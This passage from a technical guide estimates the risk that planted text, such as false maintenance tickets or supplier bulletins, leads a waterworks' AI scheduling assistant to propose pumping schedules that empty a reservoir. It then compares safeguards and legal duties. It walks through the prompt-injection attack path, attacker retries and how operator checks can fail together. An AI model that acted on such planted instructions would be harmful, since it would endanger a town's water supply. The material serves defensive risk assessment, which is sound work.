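A common-cause failure occurs when several protection layers fail together because they depend on the same thing. For hardware, engineers often allow for this with a beta factor (β), the fraction of a component's failures that have a shared cause. If two identical sensors each fail with probability q, then approximately

P(both fail) = βq + [(1 − β)q]².

With q = 0.01 and no shared causes, both sensors fail with probability 0.0001. With β = 15%, the probability is about 0.0016, or 16 times higher, and nearly all of it comes from the shared causes. Adding a third sensor of the same kind would then barely reduce the probability that all the sensors fail.

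*Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) estimated beta factors from about 12,000 maintenance notifications at six oil and gas installations. Its suggested values range from 11% for pressure safety valves to 20% for fire dampers, compared with 5% to 7% in an earlier handbook. The value for level, pressure, temperature and flow sensors rose from 6% to 15%. The installations' experience varied widely, so these averages may not suit a particular plant.

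Eastmere shouldn't use a hardware beta factor for its human checks. Beta factors are based on faults such as corrosion and poor maintenance, whereas an attacker can choose a source that both operators trust. The original chain gives a probability of 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 that both checks fail. Applying a 15% beta factor to the smaller probability raises this only to about 0.03. When both operators rely on the false summary, the probability is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

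Tantawy and colleagues calculate the dependence from the connections between systems instead. They studied a simulated chemical reactor with real control equipment, in which a data link joins the ordinary control system to the safety system. They estimated a probability of 0.033 that a direct attack defeats the control system, and 0.28 that an attacker who has already compromised the safety system can use the link to compromise the control system as well. Suppose a direct attack on the safety system succeeds with probability 0.01, which is an invented figure. Without the link, both systems fail with probability 0.01 × 0.033 = 0.00033. With it,

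0.01 × [1 − (1 − 0.033) × (1 − 0.28)] ≈ 0.003,

which is about nine times higher, even before counting attacks that cross the link in the other direction. Eastmere's analyst can do the same by tracing each check back through the data-flow diagram and asking how likely it is to fail once the ticket is false.

### Attackers who keep trying

The chain so far gives each attacker one chance to alter the advice. If an attacker makes ten independent tries, each with a probability of 0.1, at least one succeeds with probability

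1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65.

With dependent checks, the yearly frequency becomes

0.5 × 0.3 × 0.65 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.039,

or one event in about 26 years. The expected loss is then about 23,000 euros a year, 130 times the original 180.

An attacker's tries are rarely independent. If each try has a 0.1 chance of success, ten independent tries have a 0.65 chance of succeeding at least once. If instead one ticket in ten always works and the rest never do, repeating the same ticket leaves the chance at 0.1. If one ticket in five works half the time and the rest never do, the average is still 0.1, but ten tries with the same ticket have a 0.2 chance of succeeding at least once. The chance for ten related tries therefore falls between 0.1 and 0.65. An attacker can get closer to the upper end by changing the wording substantially each time, and an insider who can see the assistant's answers might do even better.

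Even 0.039 may be too low for a patient attacker, because it assumes the operators review only one false schedule. If all ten tries are independent at every stage through to the reservoir, each succeeds with probability 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.04, and the probability that at least one succeeds is 0.34. The yearly frequency would then be about 0.05. But an operator who has rejected one strange schedule will probably check the next more carefully.

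### What incident counts can supply

Incident records are the obvious source for the number of attempts. The *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (Ginter, Hale and Walhof, 2026) lists 57 publicly known attacks with physical effects worldwide in 2025, down from 76 in 2024. The report comes from the ICS STRIVE incident database and Waterfall, which has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells OT security products. But the report has clear entry rules and includes the full list of incidents, so others can check the count.

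The count includes only attacks that succeeded in causing a physical effect. It excludes even the December 2025 attack on more than 30 Polish wind and solar sites, because the power stayed on. An analyst who used the count for "attempts per year" and then multiplied it by the later probabilities would discount for failure twice.

The count also isn't a rate for any one site. Only seven of the 57 attacks were in oil and gas, water, electric power, or metals and mining. To get a rate, Eastmere would have to divide the number of water incidents by the number of comparable waterworks, then allow for unreported attacks, which Ginter and colleagues say certainly exist. Even the count of seven is imprecise, since it is compatible with a long-run average of anywhere from about three to 14 a year if incidents are independent.

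*Number of cyber incidents with a physical impact down in 2025* (Peterson, 2026) shows how easily small counts can mislead. Ginter and colleagues also report that attacks by states and hacktivists (politically motivated hackers) together doubled, from seven to 14. But attacks by states fell from six to three, while those by hacktivists rose from one to 11. Another 23 of the 57 attacks used ransomware. A criminal seeking a ransom would normally lock the utility's computers and has little reason to lower a reservoir quietly.

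The number of affected sites can also change much faster than the number of incidents. Peterson notes that three incidents in the previous year's data hit 600, 200 and 156 sites. A count by incident would record the coordinated attack on Minnesota's water systems in July 2026 as a single event.

The counts are more useful for checking the chain's final estimate. If 1,000 utilities ran assistants like Eastmere's and each had 0.039 events a year, there would be about 39 such outages annually, more than two-thirds of the worldwide total for all industries in 2025. Either far fewer utilities run such assistants, or 0.039 is too high, or investigators are blaming operators for outages that attackers caused. At 0.0003 events a year, the same utilities would have about one outage every three years, which the public record could easily miss.

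Past attacks may also be a poor guide to future attacks on Eastmere. Ginter and colleagues expect even state groups to choose the cheapest method that works, and that may no longer be attacking an exposed controller once utilities have taken theirs offline. Katell Thielemann, a Gartner analyst quoted in TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*, worries that AI will help less skilled attackers learn how control loops work.

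### Test rates and expert judgement

Tests are the best source of estimates for the middle steps of the attack chain, provided they measure the step being estimated. NRT-Bench's success rates cover everything from the attacker's message to the loss of a safety function, so using such a rate as the probability of altered advice would count the crew's failures twice.

The Wilson interval has already put the upper limit at 6% if none of Eastmere's 60 false tickets works. A simpler calculation finds the attack success rate p that would still give this result 5% of the time:

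(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so p = 4.9%.

Sixty tests without a failure are therefore still consistent with a failure rate of about 5%. At that rate, at least one of ten independent tries would succeed with probability 0.40. With dependent checks, the upper estimate of the frequency would fall only from 0.039 to 0.024 a year.

The analyst has to ask experts to estimate the number of attempts, and often late correction as well. Structured expert judgement makes their guesses easier to compare and criticise. Each question needs to specify the event and period precisely, as in "In the next 12 months, how many separate attackers will try to plant false material in something the assistant reads?" Without the word "separate", one expert may count a campaign of ten tickets as one attempt and another may count it as ten. The chain accounts for repeated tries later, so counting them here as well would inflate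 the result.

The experts answer alone before discussing anything, so that the most senior person doesn't set the number for everyone. Each gives a low, middle and high value, with reasons. They then compare reasons and may revise their answers. The analyst can also ask a few questions with known answers, such as how many contractors' accounts remained open after their contracts ended last year. If the true answers keep falling outside an expert's ranges, that expert's other ranges are probably too narrow.

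The analyst should decide how to combine the experts' answers before seeing them. If three experts expect 0.1, 0.5 and 2 attempts a year, the median is 0.5 but the mean is 0.87. The mean is better for calculating an expected loss if each expert is equally likely to be right, while the median is less affected by one extreme answer. The analyst should also keep all three answers, because a twentyfold disagreement is worth knowing about.

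Eastmere should also ask each person only about the steps they know. A control-room supervisor can judge whether the night shift would notice a falling reservoir level, but has no special knowledge of attackers' plans. Security specialists may not know much about those plans either, and experts in general have a poor record of forecasting political events and conflicts.

### Ranges, Monte Carlo simulation and sensitivity analysis

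The inputs are so uncertain that a single answer of 0.0003 is misleading. The analyst can instead give each input a range that has a 90% chance of containing the true value. The last column below shows the yearly frequency at each end of an input's range, with the other inputs held at their middle values.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Events per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.00006 to 0.0015 |
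| Reaches the assistant | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.00015 to 0.0006 |
| Alters the advice | 0.033 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.0001 to 0.0009 |
| Operator accepts it | 0.08 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.00012 to 0.00075 |
| Nobody corrects it | 0.033 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.0001 to 0.0009 |

Multiplying all the low values gives about 0.000001, and multiplying all the high values gives 0.07. That range is too wide to be useful, because the five inputs are unlikely to all be at the same extreme. Monte Carlo simulation gives a more realistic range by drawing a random value from each input's range, multiplying the values, and repeating this thousands of times.

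If the inputs vary independently and follow lognormal distributions, so that each is as likely to fall below half its median as to exceed double it, 90% of the results lie between about 0.00002 and 0.004. About one run in five exceeds Eastmere's target of 0.001. The average is also close to 0.001, more than three times the median, because a few high results raise it. The expected loss is therefore closer to 580 euros a year than to the 180 based on the median.

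The last column of the table is a simple sensitivity analysis. The number of attempts matters most, because it has the widest range. Chambers and colleagues found only one such analysis among the 15 LOPA studies they reviewed, and it varied a single input.

An analyst should also vary the assumptions behind the chain. Treating the checks as dependent gives 0.006, which is above the simulation's 90% range, and allowing repeated tries gives 0.039, about ten times the top of that range. More runs would not show this, because every run multiplies the same five inputs as if the operators' checks were independent and the attacker tried only once. Eastmere would learn more from watching what operators look at before they accept a schedule than from refining the curves.

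### Can a deliberate attack have a probability?

Some risk analysts object to the whole calculation because attackers can study Eastmere's defences and change their plans, whereas a pump's failure rate doesn't depend on what the utility believes about it. If Eastmere acts on an estimate of 0.5 attempts a year, that could make the estimate wrong.

*Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (Cox, 2008) criticises the formula that US agencies used to set priorities for protecting infrastructure against terrorism. One objection is that the terms may be correlated, in which case multiplying them can rank risks in the wrong order. As an exaggerated example, suppose an insider plants a false ticket on half of all nights, and the ticket works only when the pump-status screen is out of order, which is also half of all nights. Multiplying gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, but the insider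 can see the screen and chooses exactly the nights when it is broken, so the true figure is 0.5. Now suppose a supplier who can't see the control room sends false bulletins on 60% of nights, and a bulletin would work on 60% of nights. Multiplying gives 0.36, so the formula ranks the supplier above the insider, even though the insider is the greater danger.

Attackers' ability to adapt also complicates a utility's comparison of safeguards. Suppose each attempt through a ticket has a 0.012 chance of success and each attempt through a bulletin has a 0.008 chance. If all the attackers use tickets and make 0.5 attempts a year, the expected frequency is 0.006 successful attacks a year. A safeguard that cuts the chance of success through a ticket to 0.001 would lower this frequency to 0.0005 if the attackers kept using tickets. If they switched to bulletins, the frequency would be 0.004, a reduction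 of only a third.

Cox proposes modelling the attacker's choice instead. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism*, he concluded that the defender should predict the attacker's best response to each possible defence and choose a defence accordingly. This would have caught the switch to bulletins. But it requires the analyst to know what the attacker wants and can see, and an outside attacker who never sees the assistant's answers may not know which route is better.

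The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) accepts that a framework treating risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequence is suitable in principle. This is compatible with much of Cox's criticism, because the function need not be a simple product. Tantawy and colleagues use probabilities for attacks, but acknowledge that researchers still dispute how to assign them and have no agreed data like the failure rates for equipment. They based their probabilities on their own penetration tests and a public database of software flaws.

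The objections are strongest against the number of attempts, and Eastmere can do a good deal without it. The rest of the chain gives the probability of success *if* someone tries:

0.3 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.0006.

This estimate rises to 0.012 if the checks are dependent, and to 0.078 if the attacker also gets ten independent tries. These figures still depend on the type of attacker, since an insider who can choose the night will do better than an outsider who can't. But tests and exercises can improve the figures without predicting how often attackers will try. The figures can also be used to rank the paths open to the same attacker, though rankings across different attackers are less reliable, as the insider and the supplier show.

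The analyst can then work backwards from the target of 0.001 events a year to find how many attempts Eastmere could tolerate:

tolerable attempts per year = target ÷ probability of success per attempt.

| Assumption | Success per attempt | Tolerable attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Independent checks, one try | 0.0006 | 1.7 a year |
| Dependent checks, one try | 0.012 | One in 12 years |
| Dependent checks, ten independent tries | 0.078 | One in 78 years |

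The three experts who expected 0.1, 0.5 and 2 attempts a year would disagree about the top row, since only the third expects more than 1.7. But even the lowest estimate, one attempt in ten years, is more than Eastmere could tolerate with dependent checks, so the utility can deal with the shift summary without waiting for the experts to agree.

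## Choosing safeguards and keeping the scenarios current

Eastmere's target is no more than 0.001 outages a year from false pumping schedules, but its estimate with dependent checks is 0.006. The utility has five options, each acting at a different point on the attack path.

| Option | Example at Eastmere | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the AI's authority | The assistant can only choose from schedules that engineers have approved | Execution: the advice can't be as bad |
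| Block a way in | A supervisor confirms any ticket that takes a pump out of service before the assistant can read it | Precondition |
| Strengthen a protection layer | The PLC starts extra pumps at a fixed low level, whatever the schedule | Duration |
| Accept the risk | A named manager signs for it until a fixed date | Nowhere |
| Do without the AI | A conventional program plans the pumping | The whole path disappears |

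Reducing the assistant's authority is often the most dependable option, because it works whatever the planted text contains. Suppose the assistant can only choose from a dozen schedules that engineers have written and simulated to confirm that each keeps the reservoir above its limit on the hottest day of the year. An attacker could still make the assistant pick a wasteful schedule, but not a dangerous one. If a pump really is out for repair and none of the schedules fits, an engineer plans that shift by hand.

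Utilities that have already paid for an AI component tend to forget the last option, which is to do without it. CISA and its eight partner agencies advise operators to check first whether an established technology would meet the need. A conventional scheduling program reads levels and pump status but no tickets, so prompt injection can't affect it, although falsified measurements can. Suppose the assistant saves Eastmere 10,000 euros a year in electricity and a conventional program would save 8,000. The assistant then saves only 2,000 euros a year more, which is less than the 3,600 euros that Eastmere expects to lose from false schedules.

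Accepting the risk is reasonable when the estimated risk is below the target or every safeguard would cost more than it is worth. The manager who accepts the risk should record the assumptions behind the estimate so that later readers can tell when they no longer hold.

### What the nine agencies recommended

The joint guidance of December 2025 contains four recommendations that bear directly on Eastmere's path.

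| Recommendation | What it hinders at Eastmere | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Push data out of the OT network without giving the AI lasting access back in | An intruder's move from the assistant's server to the PLC | The operator types in a false schedule |
| Keep a human in the loop for active control | Acceptance of the schedule | The operator checks it against a false summary |
| Keep a way back to conventional automation or manual operation | The hours that a false schedule stays in force | Nobody realises it is time to switch |
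| Don't use language models for safety decisions | More dangerous outcomes, such as a relaxed chlorine limit | Ordinary advice can still cut off the water |

To strengthen these measures, the agencies recommend training staff to check AI output against other sensors and their own senses. At Eastmere, an operator could phone the pumping station and ask whether the second large pump is running. For AI that actively updates control logic, the agencies recommend using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to trigger human involvement, because a problem can escalate before anyone notices it.

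They also advise operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems. Eastmere could switch to a standard pumping timetable whenever the reservoir falls below 3,600 cubic metres, which would leave three hours before the low limit even at high demand. With a fixed threshold, the night operator does not have to decide whether the assistant is wrong.

In their fourth and firmest recommendation, the agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT because they can invent plausible falsehoods. The agencies define safety as the physical safety of people and property. A bad pumping schedule could leave a hospital dependent on tankers, even though scheduling looks like an efficiency decision under that definition. Eastmere should classify each of the assistant's tasks by the worst outcome in the severity table that it could cause, regardless of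 how the product brochure describes the task.

The agencies also recommend that logs identify the AI separately from any human user. This would help Eastmere's investigators distinguish the assistant's part in a bad schedule from the operator's. Although such logs wouldn't stop the first attack, they could help shorten a second one.

The guidance is voluntary and gives no figures for how much each measure reduces the risk. A utility that can't afford every measure still has to decide which to buy first.

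### Four defence arrangements in the healthcare study

Nagaraja and Bahsi compared combinations of safeguards on the attack trees they built for a healthcare assistant. On the prompt-injection path, the attacker has five ways to take over what reaches the model before injecting text. The researchers changed the CVSS ratings of the steps that each safeguard hinders and recalculated the path. They also gave each safeguard a cost level from 1 (a minor configuration change) to 4 (an organisation-wide programme).

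| Arrangement | Ways in | Injection | Whole path | Score | Cost level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 7.5 | – |
| Harden the easiest way in | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 | 6.5 | 3 |
| Harden all five ways in | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–3 |
| Add prompt guardrails only | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 5.9 | 1–3 |
| Harden all five and add human approval | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–4 |

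Securing only one entry route helped little. Tying sessions to approved devices cut the exploitability of a hijacked computer from 3.89 to 1.62, but an attacker could still steal a login or be a malicious employee, and both routes scored 2.84. The same applies to a plant. If Eastmere's supervisor confirms tickets but nobody confirms vendor bulletins, an attacker who can post a bulletin still has a way in.

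The best arrangement of safeguards also depends on the attack path. For attacks on the software that coordinates the assistant's tasks, safeguards on the execution step alone brought the path down to 1.62, as low as hardening every precondition did. These safeguards included signed messages between agents and a list of permitted tasks. Both are strict rules that a program can enforce, whereas prompt guardrails try to make hostile text less persuasive.

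Eastmere should be more careful with the numbers, because the researchers assigned the effect of each safeguard instead of measuring it. Any safeguard that raises a step's complexity from low to high multiplies that step's exploitability by 0.44 ÷ 0.77, or 0.57, whether the safeguard stops nearly every attack or hardly any. Labelling data and instructions separately in the prompt gets this full reduction at cost level 1, but David C's argument about labels suggests that it deserves a smaller one.

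Nagaraja and Bahsi also conclude that once one stage is hard enough, further safeguards on the other bring diminishing returns, and that their method helps organisations avoid "double-paying". That follows from taking the minimum of the two stages, but Eastmere's frequency is a product, so the conclusion doesn't apply to it. Halving the chance that an operator accepts a false schedule halves the number of outages, even if another step is much harder for the attacker.

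Human approval has the same problem. It didn't improve the score once all five ways in were hardened, and it has the highest cost level because of the staff it needs. But if the hospital left the ways in alone and combined guardrails with human approval, the formula would give min(3.89, 1.62) = 1.62, the same score as hardening all five. The researchers didn't list that combination. It might appeal to a plant that can't control its suppliers' accounts, although the score is the same whether the approver reads carefully or just clicks through.

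Alarms, logs and audits don't affect the score because they don't make attacks harder to carry out. The researchers treat them as a separate way to reduce losses. At a waterworks they can prevent the loss altogether, since even at high demand a full reservoir takes more than six hours to reach its limit. A utility that chose its safeguards by exploitability alone would therefore undervalue a good level alarm.

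### Are zones and conduits enough?

Many plants already follow ISA/IEC 62443, the main international series of standards for the security of industrial control systems. Under ISA/IEC 62443-3-2, the part on risk assessment, the owner defines the system, divides it into zones (groups of equipment with similar security needs) and conduits (the connections between zones), assesses the risk to each, and sets a target level of security. If the risk is higher than the owner can tolerate, the owner carries out a more detailed assessment.

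Scott Reynolds, a past president of the International Society of Automation, says in Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment* that anyone following the standards "should have little risk from embedded AI". He reasons that zones allow only the communication that the owner has explicitly approved, so they block an AI feature that tries to contact anything else.

However, an attacker can put harmful text into traffic that the owner has approved. Nagaraja and Bahsi's trees include this route, in which a translator, a knowledge base or another trusted tool passes hidden instructions to the model. Firewalls can check a document's source and format, but those checks won't catch a false statement about a pump that comes from the right server in the right format.

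Eastmere's own traffic shows where each side is right.

| Event | Would strict zones stop it? |
|---|---|
| An AI feature in a pump controller contacts its maker's cloud | Yes, unless Eastmere has approved the connection |
| An intruder on the assistant's server tries to reach the PLC | Yes |
| The former contractor files a false ticket | No, because the assistant needs the ticket store |
| Somebody posts a false bulletin from a supplier's account | No, for the same reason |
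| The operator types a false schedule into SCADA | No, because the schedule doesn't cross a conduit |

Reynolds was speaking of AI embedded in control equipment, where unapproved connections are a large part of the danger. He also spoke of "following" the standards, and an owner who follows the risk-assessment part properly might list planted text among the threats to a conduit. But the reason he gives covers only blocked connections, so an assessor who relied on it would have no cause to examine what the approved ones carry.

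The same article cites a 2025 IBM study that seems to support him. In it, 13% of organisations reported breaches of their AI models or applications, and 97% of those lacked proper access controls for AI. The article doesn't say how many of the organisations without a breach also lacked such controls, so the second figure is less informative than it looks. The most common incidents came through compromised applications, programming interfaces or plug-ins, which are often approved connections. Lauren Blocker of Rockwell Automation adds in the article that unexpected changes can signal a compromise even when they come from authenticated accounts.

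### Recalculating Eastmere's risk

The starting point is the estimate of 0.006 outages a year with dependent checks. The first safeguard is stricter zoning, with tighter control of accounts. Suppose a third of the false material that now reaches the assistant comes through connections and accounts that this would close. The probability of reaching the assistant falls from 0.3 to 0.2:

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.004.

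The second safeguard is an override in the PLC. A float switch, separate from the ordinary level sensor, makes the PLC start extra pumps when the reservoir falls to 2,500 cubic metres, whatever schedule the operator has entered. This assumes that the pumps can supply more than the town's peak demand. Suppose that the switch, the logic and the pumps together fail one time in ten:

0.006 × 0.1 = 0.0006.

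The table also gives results for an attacker who gets ten independent tries at altering the advice. In the last column, operators also check the schedule against the pump status in SCADA instead of the shift summary, which brings the probability of acceptance back down to 0.2 and that of an uncorrected mistake back down to 0.1.

| Safeguard | One try | Ten tries | Ten tries, with the SCADA check |
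|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.006 | 0.039 | 0.002 |
| Stricter zones | 0.004 | 0.026 | 0.0013 |
| PLC override | 0.0006 | 0.0039 | 0.0002 |
| Both | 0.0004 | 0.0026 | 0.0001 |

Stricter zones alone miss the target of 0.001 in every column. The assumption of one third is invented, but the conclusion doesn't depend heavily on it. To meet the target with one try and dependent checks, zoning would have to reduce the probability of reaching the assistant to 0.05 by stopping five-sixths of the material that gets through now. That is unlikely if most of this material arrives in tickets and bulletins.

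The override does better because it acts on the water level, so it works equally well against a false ticket, a false bulletin and an ordinary error by the assistant. Eastmere should install it and change what the operators check. Together, these two measures meet the target even if an attacker tries ten times. Stricter zones are still useful in other scenarios, such as the attacks on exposed PLCs in July 2026, in which nobody needed to deceive an AI component.

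The arithmetic doesn't account for one weakness in the override. An attacker could file a ticket claiming that the float switch is faulty and asking the crew to bypass it. The override would then depend on the same ticket store as the false schedule, which makes a common-cause failure possible. Someone should therefore inspect the switch on site before anyone bypasses it, and the bypass should end automatically after a few hours.

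### What the law requires

If Eastmere is in the European Union, its assistant may fall under the AI Act. The Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The duties for these systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them with effect from 27 July 2026, according to a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The new dates are in the amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

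| Type of high-risk system | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| Safety components in critical infrastructure (Annex III) | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I | From 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already in use before the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 in any case |

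For a high-risk system, Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life. Article 15 requires resilience against outsiders who try to alter the system's outputs, including through poisoned data and manipulated inputs. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to monitor how it works, keep its logs and assign competent people to oversee it. The Act doesn't prescribe adversarial scenarios, but a provider would find it hard to demonstrate resilience without something like them.

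It is less clear whether Eastmere's assistant is high-risk. Under the amended definition, a safety component is one intended to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or one whose failure endangers them. The amending law excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of tasks such as user assistance and performance optimisation, which seems to describe a pumping assistant. But a system still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. Eastmere's severity table, which includes a hospital relying on water tankers and a possible boil-water notice, is evidence on whether the assistant's failure would do so.

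The examples in the European Commission's guidance page, *Critical Infrastructure*, don't settle the question. The page classes an AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network as high-risk, but not a system that warns a grid control centre of coming outages, because that system is one precaution among several and doesn't act by itself. It also classes anomaly detection on electricity grids as high-risk when it supports decisions on critical functions such as load distribution, but not when a human operator checks the result. A real control room could easily meet both descriptions. In September 2026 the page still called the underlying guidelines a draft, and the Commission says the examples are not exhaustive. Eastmere should get legal advice and give the lawyer the scenarios, because a lawyer who sees only the supplier's description will probably treat the assistant as just an energy-saving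 tool.

Other duties don't depend on the AI Act's categories. The EU's NIS2 Directive requires the drinking-water suppliers it covers to have policies on risk analysis and manage supply-chain security. In the United States, the America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018 requires community water systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess risks to their computer and automated systems and review the assessment every five years. An AI component that affects the pumps belongs in both kinds of assessment, but its scenarios need revising much more often than every five years.

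### When to revise the scenarios

The joint guidance recommends updating threat models regularly with attacks specific to AI. A yearly review is a sensible minimum for Eastmere, but four kinds of event should trigger one sooner.

| Trigger | Example at Eastmere | What to redo |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The supplier retires the current model | The false-ticket tests, the matched controls and the tests of each safeguard |
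| New data source | The assistant starts reading customers' complaints | The data-flow diagram and the ways in |
| Wider authority | SCADA loads the schedule without waiting for the operator | The physical outcomes, the later steps of the path and the legal classification |
| Incident or near miss | Another utility finds a planted ticket | The number of attempts, and any step that proved easier than expected |

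A new model needs new tests even if it scores better on general benchmarks, since a defence that works with one model can do little for another. A cloud supplier may change the model without telling Eastmere, so Eastmere's contract should require notice. The agencies also want suppliers to tell customers when they find signs that an AI product can give improper advice.

Wider authority can undo earlier work very quickly. With independent checks and no override, the frequency was 0.0003 a year. If SCADA loads each schedule automatically, the probability of acceptance rises from 0.2 to 1:

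0.5 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.0015.

That is five times higher and above the target, although nobody has changed the model, the tickets or the pumps. Legal duties may also shift to the utility, because under the AI Act a utility that gives an ordinary AI system a high-risk purpose can become its provider. The amended law doesn't oblige the original supplier to hand over its documentation if it has clearly ruled out such use.

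The AI's authority can also grow without anyone deciding to expand it. If operators used to spend four minutes on each schedule and now spend ten seconds, the old acceptance rate no longer applies. Eastmere could record the time between opening a schedule and accepting it, and repeat the operators' exercise if that time falls sharply.

The agencies recommend adding attacks on AI systems to incident response plans. Eastmere's plan should list who can switch off the assistant and where to find the standard pumping timetable. After an incident, staff should copy the suspicious ticket, the retrieved text and the search index before anyone cleans them up, because the analyst will need them to work out which step failed. Staff should then warn any other utilities that use the same integrator.

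### A reviewer's checklist

A reviewer from outside the team can judge a set of scenarios with the following questions.

| Question | Answer that should cause concern |
|---|---|
| Who attacks, with what access, and through which component? | "A hacker compromises the AI" |
| Does each step follow an arrow on the current data-flow diagram? | The diagram is older than the last software change |
| Can the plant produce this outcome in the time stated? | "Catastrophic", with no volume, time or number of people |
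| Does any scenario keep every reading within its alarm limits? | Every attack sets off an alarm |
| Where does each check get its information? | From the assistant, or from something it wrote |
| When did someone last test each protection layer? | It appears on a drawing |
| Which figures come from tests, and which are guesses? | One column of unlabelled numbers |
| How often does the component fail without an attack? | The tests had no controls |
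| What if the attacker tries ten times, or changes route? | Nobody has calculated it |
| Which step does each safeguard hinder, and which paths remain? | "Defence in depth" |
| Who accepted the remaining risk, and until when? | The team that bought the AI, with no end date |
| What would make the team reopen the scenario? | Only the yearly review |

The number of scenarios is a poor guide to their quality. A utility may learn more from five scenarios with different entry points and outcomes than from fifty that all begin with a ticket and end with an empty reservoir. A reviewer with only an afternoon should take the scenario the team considers safest, identify the protection layer that contributes most to its safety, and trace that layer back to a physical sensor or a person who can see the equipment.
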